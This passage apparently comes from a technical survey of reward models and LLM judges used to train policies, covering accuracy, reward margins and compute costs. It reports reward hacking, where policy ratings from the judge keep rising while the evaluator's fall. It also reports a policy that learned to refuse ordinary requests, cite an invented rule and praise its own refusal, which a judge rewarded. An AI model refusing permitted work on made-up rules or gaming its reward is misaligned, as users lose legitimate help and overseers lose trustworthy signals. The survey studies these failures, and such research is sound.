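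Generative judges pose a further problem in reinforcement learning, because most algorithms need a number for each response. *RRC* compared two ways of getting one. The first, which is the usual one, rewards a response with the probability that the judge prefers it to a reference response from the same policy. Once the judge has written out its reasoning, this probability is often close to 0 or 1, so small and large improvements can earn almost the same reward. The second compares the sampled responses with each other and rewards each by its number of wins.

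With judges built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama, training raised the policy's AlpacaEval 2 score from 27.4% to 30.5% with the classifier, 31.4% with the generative judge's probabilities and 36.4% with its win counts. Using win counts instead of probabilities as rewards therefore mattered much more than replacing the classifier with the generative judge. Win counts might have helped the classifier too, but the main comparison did not test this. Also, unlike the classifier, the generative judge was trained on annotators' written reasons.

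### Training with or without written reasoning

Raychev and colleagues ran the most extensive trial of training models with generative judges. Their reasoning judges predicted the reference evaluator's choices between human-written stories more accurately than answer-only judges of the same size. The team then used both kinds of judge to train policies with online DPO.

1. The current policy writes two stories for each prompt.
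2. The judge compares them in both orders, and the trainer discards the pair if the two verdicts cancel out.
3. DPO raises the probability of the preferred story relative to the other.
4. The updated policy writes the next pairs.

The reference evaluator was the 32-billion-parameter answer-only judge whose choices had supplied the training labels. It rated the policies every 10 steps for about 460 steps. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning a comparison. The table shows how far the answer-only judge's policy led at its highest rating.

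| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only lead in peak Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Policies trained with answer-only judges were rated higher in seven of the eight settings, and by an average of 126 points across all eight. The interval for the difference lies entirely above zero in five settings. The intervals reflect uncertainty in the comparisons between stories, but not how much the result would change if the policies were trained again.

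The policies trained with reasoning judges also declined more, losing an average of 130 Elo between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for those trained with answer-only judges. In the run with a 4B reasoning judge and a 4B policy, the policy's rating from the reference evaluator fell from 803 to 502 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating from the judge kept rising. Individual ratings are noisy (one policy gained 128 points in ten steps), so the averages are more informative than any single drop.

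Even among reasoning judges, the most accurate was not the best for training a policy. A 4B judge saved after 250 steps of its own training produced a better policy than the version from step 300, although its accuracy was lower (79.2% versus 82.3%).

Accuracy measures how often a judge is wrong, but not which pairs it gets wrong. Suppose one judge is wrong on 20% of pairs at random, and another is wrong on only 15%, but always because it prefers stories with a twist ending. During training, the random errors partly cancel, while the consistent ones push the policy towards twist endings at every step. Raychev and colleagues argue from the DPO gradient that the effect of a wrong label depends on the pair. They did not measure whether such errors caused their result.

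The result has three limitations. The reference evaluator is an answer-only judge from the same model family, so it may favor policies trained with similar judges. The two kinds of judge also differed in training method, so written reasoning is not the only possible cause. In a follow-up with another Qwen model as evaluator, policies trained with answer-only judges won only 42 of 80 comparisons (17 of 40 with 4B judges and 25 of 40 with 14B judges), so the overall ranking remains uncertain.

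A high rating did not guarantee good writing either. With a 4B judge and a 4B policy, 94% of the stories from the best policy checkpoint trained with the answer-only judge began with the same line.

### A contrary result with a different evaluator

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with a reasoning evaluator, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The evaluator scored responses to general instructions from 0 to 9, and Qwen3 judges were trained to predict its scores. Some reasoning judges learned to imitate the evaluator's written reasoning before reinforcement learning, while others were trained with reinforcement learning alone. The table shows how well each judge agreed with the evaluator on fixed responses, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and how the evaluator rated the policies trained with that judge.

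| Judge | Agreement | Evaluator's rating of the policies late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B answer-only, with the evaluator's criteria | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B reasoning, with imitation | 89.3 | High |
| 14B answer-only | 87.8 | Low |
| 8B reasoning, without imitation | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B reasoning, with imitation | 85.9 | High |
| 4B reasoning, without imitation | 85.1 | Low |

A judge's agreement on fixed responses barely predicted how highly the policies trained with it were rated. Training with the most accurate judge in the table did not produce highly rated policies. The two 4B reasoning judges differed by less than a point in agreement, but only the one that had imitated the evaluator's reasoning produced highly rated policies.

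However, the high ratings did not reflect good answers. Liu and colleagues read about 100 outputs from a policy trained by the 4B judge. The policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests, cite an invented rule against them and praise its own refusal. GPT-4.1 also preferred these outputs to a competent model's creative writing about 90% of the time. The judge had copied the evaluator's reasoning and probably its weaknesses too.

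In both studies, the policies that did best were trained with judges that resembled the evaluator. Raychev and colleagues used an evaluator that gave no reasons, and the best policies were trained with answer-only judges. When Liu and colleagues used an evaluator that reasoned, policies did best if their judges had learned to imitate its reasoning. Neither study shows which kind of judge trains a policy that people would prefer.

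### Reward margin

Accuracy also ignores how far apart a judge's scores are. The reward margin of a pair is the absolute difference between its two scores, |r(x, A) − r(x, B)|. Small margins can slow reinforcement learning even if every pair is in the right order. For a single prompt, the gradient of the expected reward is

E[(r(x, y) − r̄) ∇ log π(y|x)],

where r̄ is the average reward of the policy's responses. If all the scores are close to the average, the gradient is close to zero and the policy barely changes. The relevant quantity is the variance of the rewards, which equals half the expected squared margin between two responses sampled from the policy.

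Razin, Wang and colleagues prove that raising the expected reward by a fixed amount takes time at least on the order of the reward variance to the power −1/3. Suppose one judge scores four equally likely responses 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and another scores them 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Both judges rank the responses identically, so they have the same accuracy. But the second judge's variance is 680 times smaller, which makes the lower bound on training time about nine times larger.

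They tested this by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The resulting judge was perfectly accurate by their standard but had a reward variance of only 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the five classifiers in the table at the start of this section. The policy's true reward rose more slowly with the compressed judge than with less accurate ones. Over longer runs, inaccurate judges are more likely to cause reward hacking, so a large margin does not make up for poor accuracy.

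Razin and colleagues found larger margins for the classifier than for the implicit reward. To make the scales comparable, they divided each judge's margins by the standard deviation of its rewards on the same test set. After training on UltraFeedback, the average margin in distribution was 1.014 for the classifier and 0.813 for the implicit reward. The averages were 0.976 and 0.763 on reworded responses, and 0.807 and 0.726 on mathematics and code. On held-out RewardMATH pairs, where the two judges were almost equally accurate, the averages were 1.602 and 1.377.

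These figures suggest that a policy would learn faster from the classifier, but they don't show it directly. The test pairs did not come from a policy in training. The standard deviation also includes score differences between prompts, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not constrain, so a judge whose scores vary widely between prompts will have a smaller normalized margin even if it separates responses to the same prompt well. The margins also can't explain Lin and colleagues' result, because DPO uses only which response the judge prefers, not how strongly it prefers it.

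The best judge can also depend on the policy, because a judge may separate one model's responses clearly but give nearly equal scores to another's. When Razin, Wang and colleagues trained several policies with four released classifiers, no classifier was best for all of them. Training with the classifier that had the largest reward variance raised that classifier's scores the most, but it didn't produce the best policies because the classifier was too inaccurate.

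### Choosing a judge for training

Held-out accuracy helps rule out weak judges, but a lead of a few points is a poor reason to choose one strong judge over another. A better test uses pairs of responses from the policy being trained, with new pairs added as training proceeds. Results by category also matter, because a good average can hide a weakness that training can exploit. For reinforcement learning, developers should also check how widely the judge's scores vary among responses to the same prompt.

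The most reliable test is a short training run with each leading candidate. People, or at least an evaluator unlike any of the judges, should compare the resulting policies at several checkpoints, because the last checkpoint is often not the best. Without such a test, the available evidence favors a classifier over an implicit reward. It doesn't support a similar default choice between classifiers and generative judges, or between judges that reason and judges that don't.

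## What each judge costs to train and run

For a single comparison, a reasoning judge needs only slightly more computation than a classifier of the same size, though it takes much longer because it has to write out its reasoning. The difference in computation becomes large when a developer adds votes, compares many responses or trains the judge by reinforcement learning. Extra votes usually add a few points of accuracy. On mathematics problems with a small computation budget, generating more candidate answers helps more than having the judge reason more.

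### The cost of one comparison

A language model performs about 2 operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) uses this estimate for the tokens a model writes, and it also holds for the tokens a model reads. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore performs about 16 billion operations per token.

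For a 300-token prompt with two 400-token responses, the classifier reads 1,400 tokens, because it reads the prompt once with each response. The implicit reward doubles this to 2,800, because the reference model must score the responses too. A generative judge reads the prompt and both responses together, along with perhaps 200 tokens of instructions, which comes to 1,300. An answer-only judge then writes a single token, while a reasoning judge might write 500.

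| Judge | Tokens processed | Operations (trillions) | Multiple of the classifier's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 1,400 | 22 | 1.0 |
| Implicit reward | 2,800 | 45 | 2.0 |
| Answer-only judge | 1,301 | 21 | 0.9 |
| Reasoning judge, one verdict | 1,800 | 29 | 1.3 |
| Reasoning judge, 32 votes | 17,300 | 277 | 12.4 |
| Reasoning judge, 32 votes in each order | 34,600 | 554 | 24.7 |

The software processes the input once for all 32 votes by storing the model's intermediate results and reusing them. Without that reuse, the votes would take 922 trillion operations. Splitting the 32 votes between the two response orders, 16 in each, guards against position bias with less computation. It takes 298 trillion operations, 8% more than 32 votes in one order.

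The estimate leaves out attention, the step in which each token draws on the tokens before it. The compute for attention grows with the square of the number of tokens. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan et al., 2025) gives a formula for it. By this formula, attention in an 8-billion-parameter Llama adds about 3% to the estimate for the single verdict above and about 15% to the estimate for a verdict with 8,192 tokens of reasoning.

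Wang and colleagues report a much larger difference, with a generative judge using more than 100 times as much computation as a classifier of similar size. They count only generated tokens, treating a classifier's score as one token and a judge's reasoning as hundreds. If the tokens each model reads are also counted, the ratio in this example is 1.3, and even 8,192 tokens of reasoning would raise it only to about 7. Their figure is a better guide to waiting time than to total computation.

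### Waiting time

A classifier can process all the tokens of a response at once because the text already exists. A reasoning judge generates its tokens one at a time, so 500 tokens take 500 passes through the network. In each pass, the chip fetches all the model's weights from memory. At 16 bits per weight, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes. An NVIDIA H100, a common data-center chip, can fetch about 3.35 terabytes per second, so writing 500 tokens takes at least 2.4 seconds. The same chip can perform nearly 1,000 trillion operations per second at its peak. Even at a third of that speed, the classifier finishes in less than a tenth of a second.

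Extra votes add less delay than longer reasoning does. The chip can use each fetch of the weights to generate several texts at once, so a few votes take little longer than one until the chip runs out of capacity. In Montgomery and colleagues' timings, a 32-billion-parameter model on an H100 took 273 seconds to write one long solution to a competition mathematics problem, 288 seconds to write four and 1,434 seconds to write 32.

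Montgomery and colleagues then timed two judges on those 32 solutions. A classifier with 1.5 billion parameters took 1.66 seconds. Heimdall, a reasoning judge with 32 billion parameters, took 3,424 seconds to check all of them twice, more than 2,000 times as long. By the researchers' operation counts, Heimdall did about 150 times as much computation. Both ratios are larger because Heimdall has about 20 times as many parameters as the classifier.

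### Choosing among many responses

Developers often need to pick the best of many responses rather than the better of two. For N responses, a classifier computes N scores. A judge that compares two at a time needs N(N − 1)/2 verdicts to compare every pair, or N − 1 to run a knockout tournament. The next table applies the same token counts to 16 responses.

| Method | Model outputs | Operations (trillions) |
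|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 16 scores | 179 |
| Implicit reward | 16 scores from two models | 358 |
| Reasoning judge, knockout | 15 verdicts | 432 |
| Reasoning judge, every pair | 120 verdicts | 3,456 |
| Reasoning judge, all responses in one prompt | 1 set of ratings | 174 |

Doubling the number of responses doubles the compute the classifier needs but roughly quadruples the compute needed to compare every pair. Judging each pair in both orders doubles the compute for pairwise comparison.

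The knockout saves most of that compute but is less reliable, because a single wrong verdict can eliminate the best response. If the judge is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the best of 16 responses survives all four rounds only 41% of the time. The rounds must also run in sequence, whereas a full comparison can run all 120 verdicts in parallel if enough chips are free.

Rating all the responses in one prompt avoids the repeated reading. Lee and colleagues' generative judge works this way, and so does DeepSeek-GRM (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*), a 27-billion-parameter judge trained to write its own criteria before scoring. The figure in the table assumes 250 written tokens per response, the same rate as for a pair. At that rate the judge needs about as many operations as the classifier, but it has to write 4,000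 tokens in sequence for 16 responses, which takes eight times as long as a single pairwise verdict. A prompt with 16 responses is also harder than the prompts in Lee and colleagues' training data, which had two to eight.

In reinforcement learning, if the policy writes eight responses to each prompt, a classifier scores eight texts per prompt. The win counts that worked well in *RRC* require up to 28 pairwise comparisons for the same eight responses.

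### The gain from extra votes

In the worked example, 32 votes take 9.6 times as many operations as one. Mahan and colleagues report that the extra votes improved their best reasoning judge's scores. When the judge was trained on UltraFeedback, 32 votes added 1.6 points on UltraFeedback and 3.8 on *RewardBench*. When it was trained on UltraInteract, they added 4.6 points on UltraInteract and 4.9 on *RewardBench*.

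Voting corrects only the errors that vary from sample to sample. If each sample independently has a 60% chance of being right about a pair, the majority of 32 will be right about 87% of the time. At 40%, the majority will be right only about 13% of the time, so voting makes the judge less accurate on that pair. Voting raises overall accuracy when there are more pairs of the first kind than the second.

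Voting over 32 samples barely helped one of Mahan and colleagues' judges, which was trained to imitate explanations from a model that had been given the correct verdict. After the judge's last round of training on UltraInteract, voting raised its accuracy from 90.4% to 90.8% in distribution and left it at 58.2% on *RewardBench*. Its samples probably agreed with one another nearly every time, even when they were wrong.

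The gain from averaging samples also depends on the subject. Wang and colleagues averaged the scores from 32 samples of their generative judge, which added 1.3 points on RM-Bench and 3.5 on JudgeBench. The JudgeBench gain came from logic, where accuracy rose from 73.5% to 83.7%, and coding, where it rose from 76.2% to 83.3%. (The coding scores are consistent with a set of only 42 pairs, so that gain may amount to three pairs.) Accuracy fell slightly on general knowledge and did not change on mathematics. On the chat part of RM-Bench, the gain was 0.3 points. Two more of their judges, trained on the English and multilingual parts of the data, gained about 8 points on logic and nothing on chat.

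A reasoning error is unlikely to recur in most of 32 attempts, but a gap in the model's knowledge will affect nearly all of them. On chat, the samples may all reflect the same preferences, in which case drawing more of them will not bring the judge's verdicts closer to the annotators'.

DeepSeek-GRM adds up the scores from its samples. Each sample gives every response a whole number from 1 to 10, so 32 samples give totals from 32 to 320, and this finer scale breaks many ties. The judge also writes new criteria for each sample. Some of those criteria are poor, so Liu and colleagues trained a second model, which adds little compute, to recognize sound critiques and guide how the scores are combined.

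Even modest voting requires a lot of computation when a judge helps to train a policy. Raychev and colleagues found that 5 or 16 votes made their reasoning judges modestly more accurate, but they used one verdict per order in policy training to save computation. Each training step used 192 prompts with two responses each, so the judge gave 384 verdicts per step and about 177,000 over 460 steps. With 16 votes per order, it would have given 2.8 million. Wang and colleagues consider generative judges much less practical than classifiers for training policies, but useful for small evaluations.

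### The cost of training

Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, about 2 to run the model forward and 4 to work out how to change the weights. For the pair in the worked example, a classifier needs 67 trillion operations per pass over the data, while DPO needs 90 trillion because the reference model also has to run forward. The reference model never changes, so a developer who makes several passes can store its log-probabilities during the first and reuse them.

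A developer who already wants a DPO-trained chat model gets the implicit reward without any extra training, as long as the reference model is still available. However, every later comparison takes twice the compute, and implicit rewards are usually less accurate on chat preferences.

An answer-only judge also trains in an ordinary supervised pass, which takes about 62 trillion operations per pair, or twice that if it trains on both orders. A reasoning judge takes far more compute because it has to generate its own training text. With GRPO and eight samples of 500 tokens, sampling takes about 85 trillion operations per pair. Training on the eight texts, each with its copy of the input, takes another 691 trillion. The total of 776 trillion is nearly 12 times the operations the classifier needs.

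For 60,000 pairs, roughly the size of the UltraFeedback set that Mahan and colleagues used, these figures come to about 3.5 hours for the classifier, 4.5 for DPO and 39 for the reasoning judge on one H100 running at a third of its peak speed. The 39 hours is an underestimate, because chips run well below a third of peak speed when they generate text.

Lee and colleagues had their generative judge write eight analyses of up to 8,192 tokens for each of 43,201 prompts, or about 346,000 analyses in all. Because this took so much compute, they trained each judge only once, which weakens the evidence about reasoning judges.

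Stopping training early can lose much of the gain in a judge's accuracy. Raychev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge with 16 prompts per step and eight samples per prompt. Its accuracy rose from 59.7% at the start to 68.7% after 150 steps and 82.3% when training ended at 300.

Mahan and colleagues' method needs less sampling because it generates reasoning for each training pair in only one round. Unlike a classifier, the judge still has to generate an analysis for every pair.

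### Fixed budgets on checkable answers

Singhi and colleagues compared two ways of spending a fixed amount of computation on a mathematics problem. In the first, a model writes many solutions and the most common final answer wins, a method called self-consistency. In the second, the model writes fewer solutions and a reasoning judge checks each of them several times. If a check is λ times as long as a solution, the cost of S solutions with V checks each, measured in solutions, is

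S(1 + λV).

The trained judge's token limit was twice the solver's, so λ, the compute for one check relative to one solution, is 2. Checking one solution 32 times then takes as much compute as writing 64 more solutions. The formula leaves out the tokens that the judge reads, so it slightly understates the judge's compute.

One study used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both to solve competition problems from the MATH dataset and to judge the solutions. With 32 checks per solution, the judge matched self-consistency, which picks the most common answer, using a quarter as many solutions but 8 times as much computation, including the checks. To improve on self-consistency's best result by 3.8%, it needed 128 times as much computation.

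The judge outperforms self-consistency at large budgets because self-consistency stops improving at about 128 solutions. It was most useful on hard problems. On the harder AIME 2024 competition, it almost doubled the share of problems solved, but with 256 times the computation. For QwQ-32B, a model that already reasons at length, the judge matched self-consistency at 4 times the computation and gained 2.5% at 16 times. On MATH, the best use of a growing budget was to add solutions faster than checks. Singhi and colleagues' fitted curves imply about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each for a tenfold larger budget.

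Their study had no classifier. Montgomery and colleagues added one, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. On AIME 2025, with 32 solutions per problem, choosing the classifier's top-scoring solution gave the right answer 60.8% of the time, compared with 66.6% for self-consistency. A method that uses only the top score can choose a wrong answer if even a few wrong solutions score very high.

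The classifier did better when its scores were used to weight the vote. Suppose five solutions give the answer 12 with an average score of 0.3, and three give 15 with an average of 0.8. Self-consistency picks 12 because it is the most common answer. The weighted vote picks 15 because its scores add up to 2.4, compared with 1.5 for 12. This method reached 68.8% on AIME 2025, and a variant that penalizes rare answers reached 69.1%. Scoring the solutions took only 2% as much compute as writing them.

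Heimdall, which also took the number of matching answers into account, needed 31,000 trillion operations to check 32 solutions once, compared with 20,000 trillion to write them. With 5,000 trillion operations in total, the classifier with voting was 6.1 points more accurate than Heimdall, and with 10,000 trillion it was 2.5 points more accurate. Heimdall did best with two checks per solution, and it was more accurate than the classifier only above 22,000 trillion operations, or about 22.5 minutes per problem on one H100.

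The classifier does better at small budgets because it leaves nearly all the computation for writing solutions, and no judge can select a correct answer that the solver never produced. The exact crossover is less certain. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so 2.5 points is less than one problem, and the intervals that Montgomery and colleagues report cover the random choice of solutions but not the choice of problems. A different classifier or a smaller reasoning judge would also shift the crossover.

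### Budgets for preferences

These crossovers do not apply to chat preferences, because self-consistency requires final answers that can match, and two good replies to a request for advice rarely match. Mahan and colleagues' judges, which are all built on the same 8-billion-parameter model, still allow a rough comparison. The next table lists their accuracy after UltraFeedback training alongside the operation counts from the worked example. The reasoning judge's scores come from its last round of training, where voting added slightly less than the headline gains.

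| Judge | Operations (trillions) | UltraFeedback | *RewardBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only judge | 21 | 73–74% | 78.9% |
| Classifier | 22 | 73–74% | Below 78.9% |
| Reasoning judge, one verdict | 29 | 72.1% | 79.2% |
| Reasoning judge, 32 votes | 277 | 73.6% | 82.6% |

On preferences similar to their training data, the two judges that use the least computation are the best choice, since the reasoning judge only matches them with ten times the computation. On *RewardBench*, the answer-only judge is nearly as accurate as the reasoning judge when the latter gives a single verdict, but the reasoning judge leads by 3 to 4 points when it votes over 32 verdicts. Most of that lead comes from safety questions, as the two judges did about equally well on chat and on mathematics and code.

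A developer could spend the same money on a larger classifier. One with 70 billion parameters would need 196 trillion operations for the pair in the example, fewer than the 32 votes would need. A similar increase in size raised the score of Malik and colleagues' classifier on *RewardBench 2* by 3.3 points. The benchmarks differ too much to show which option is better value, so a developer considering 32 votes should also test a larger classifier.

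Liu and colleagues found that sampling more votes from a generative judge could improve accuracy more than training a larger one. With 32 votes, the 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM roughly matched a 671-billion-parameter version. However, the larger model uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for any one token. On the example pair, it would need about 133 trillion operations for one verdict, while 32 votes from the smaller judge would need less memory but 934 trillion operations.

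A classifier of the same size as DeepSeek-GRM scored 68.3% on the human votes in PPE, ahead of GPT-4o (67.1%) and the baseline generative judge (64.2%). On RMB, which covers everyday uses, the classifier scored 57.9% and the generative baseline 64.8%. With only enough compute for a single score or verdict, which of the two judges preferences better depends on the test.

A hybrid may be a better use of extra computation than voting. LatentRM generates one analysis, and a second copy of the model processes it along with the responses. With the token counts above, this takes about 58 trillion operations, 2.6 times as many as the classifier and about a fifth as many as 32 votes. LatentRM beat Lee and colleagues' classifier by 7.1 points on *RM-Bench* and 6.3 on PPE Correctness.
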